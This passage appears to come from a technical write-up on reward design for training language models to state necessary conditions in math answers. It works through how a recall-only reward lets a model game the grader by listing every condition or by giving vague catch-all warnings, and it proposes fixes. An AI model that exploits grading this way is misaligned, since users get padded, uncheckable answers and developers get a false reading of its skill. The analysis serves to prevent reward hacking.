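When the reward scores conditions by recall alone, listing all eight gets as much reward as the exact answer. Suppose a model tries to state only the necessary conditions. It finds both 60% of the time and only a ≠ 0 the other 40%. Its average reward with recall alone is 0.90, so it could do better by always listing all eight. Under the proposed reward, its average is 0.93, while listing all eight gets only 0.70.

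The long list still earns more than stating nothing, so a model that can't identify the necessary conditions might learn to give it. Including problems that need no conditions reduces this incentive. If they make up half of the training set, always giving the long list earns 0.60 on average, less than the 0.75 earned by never stating a condition. Only a model that distinguishes between the two kinds of problem can earn 1.

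In the earlier example with eight attempts at ax = b, the proposed reward would give 1 to the two complete answers, 0.5 to the four that omit the condition and 0 to the two wrong ones. The advantages would be about 1.32, 0 and −1.32. Training would therefore favour the answers that state the condition. The original reward gave these answers the same score as the incomplete ones.

The grader would also have to reject vague warnings. "This holds wherever the formula is valid" covers every exception, but a user reading it wouldn't know to check whether a is zero. An answer should earn credit for recall only if it names a condition the user can check.

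Grading errors matter more in training than in testing because the model can learn to exploit them. Grading on generated problems with known exceptions would be safer than relying on a language model to decide which conditions are necessary. After training, developers should test the model with a different grader and with kinds of conditions absent from its training, and check whether its accuracy on ordinary problems has fallen.
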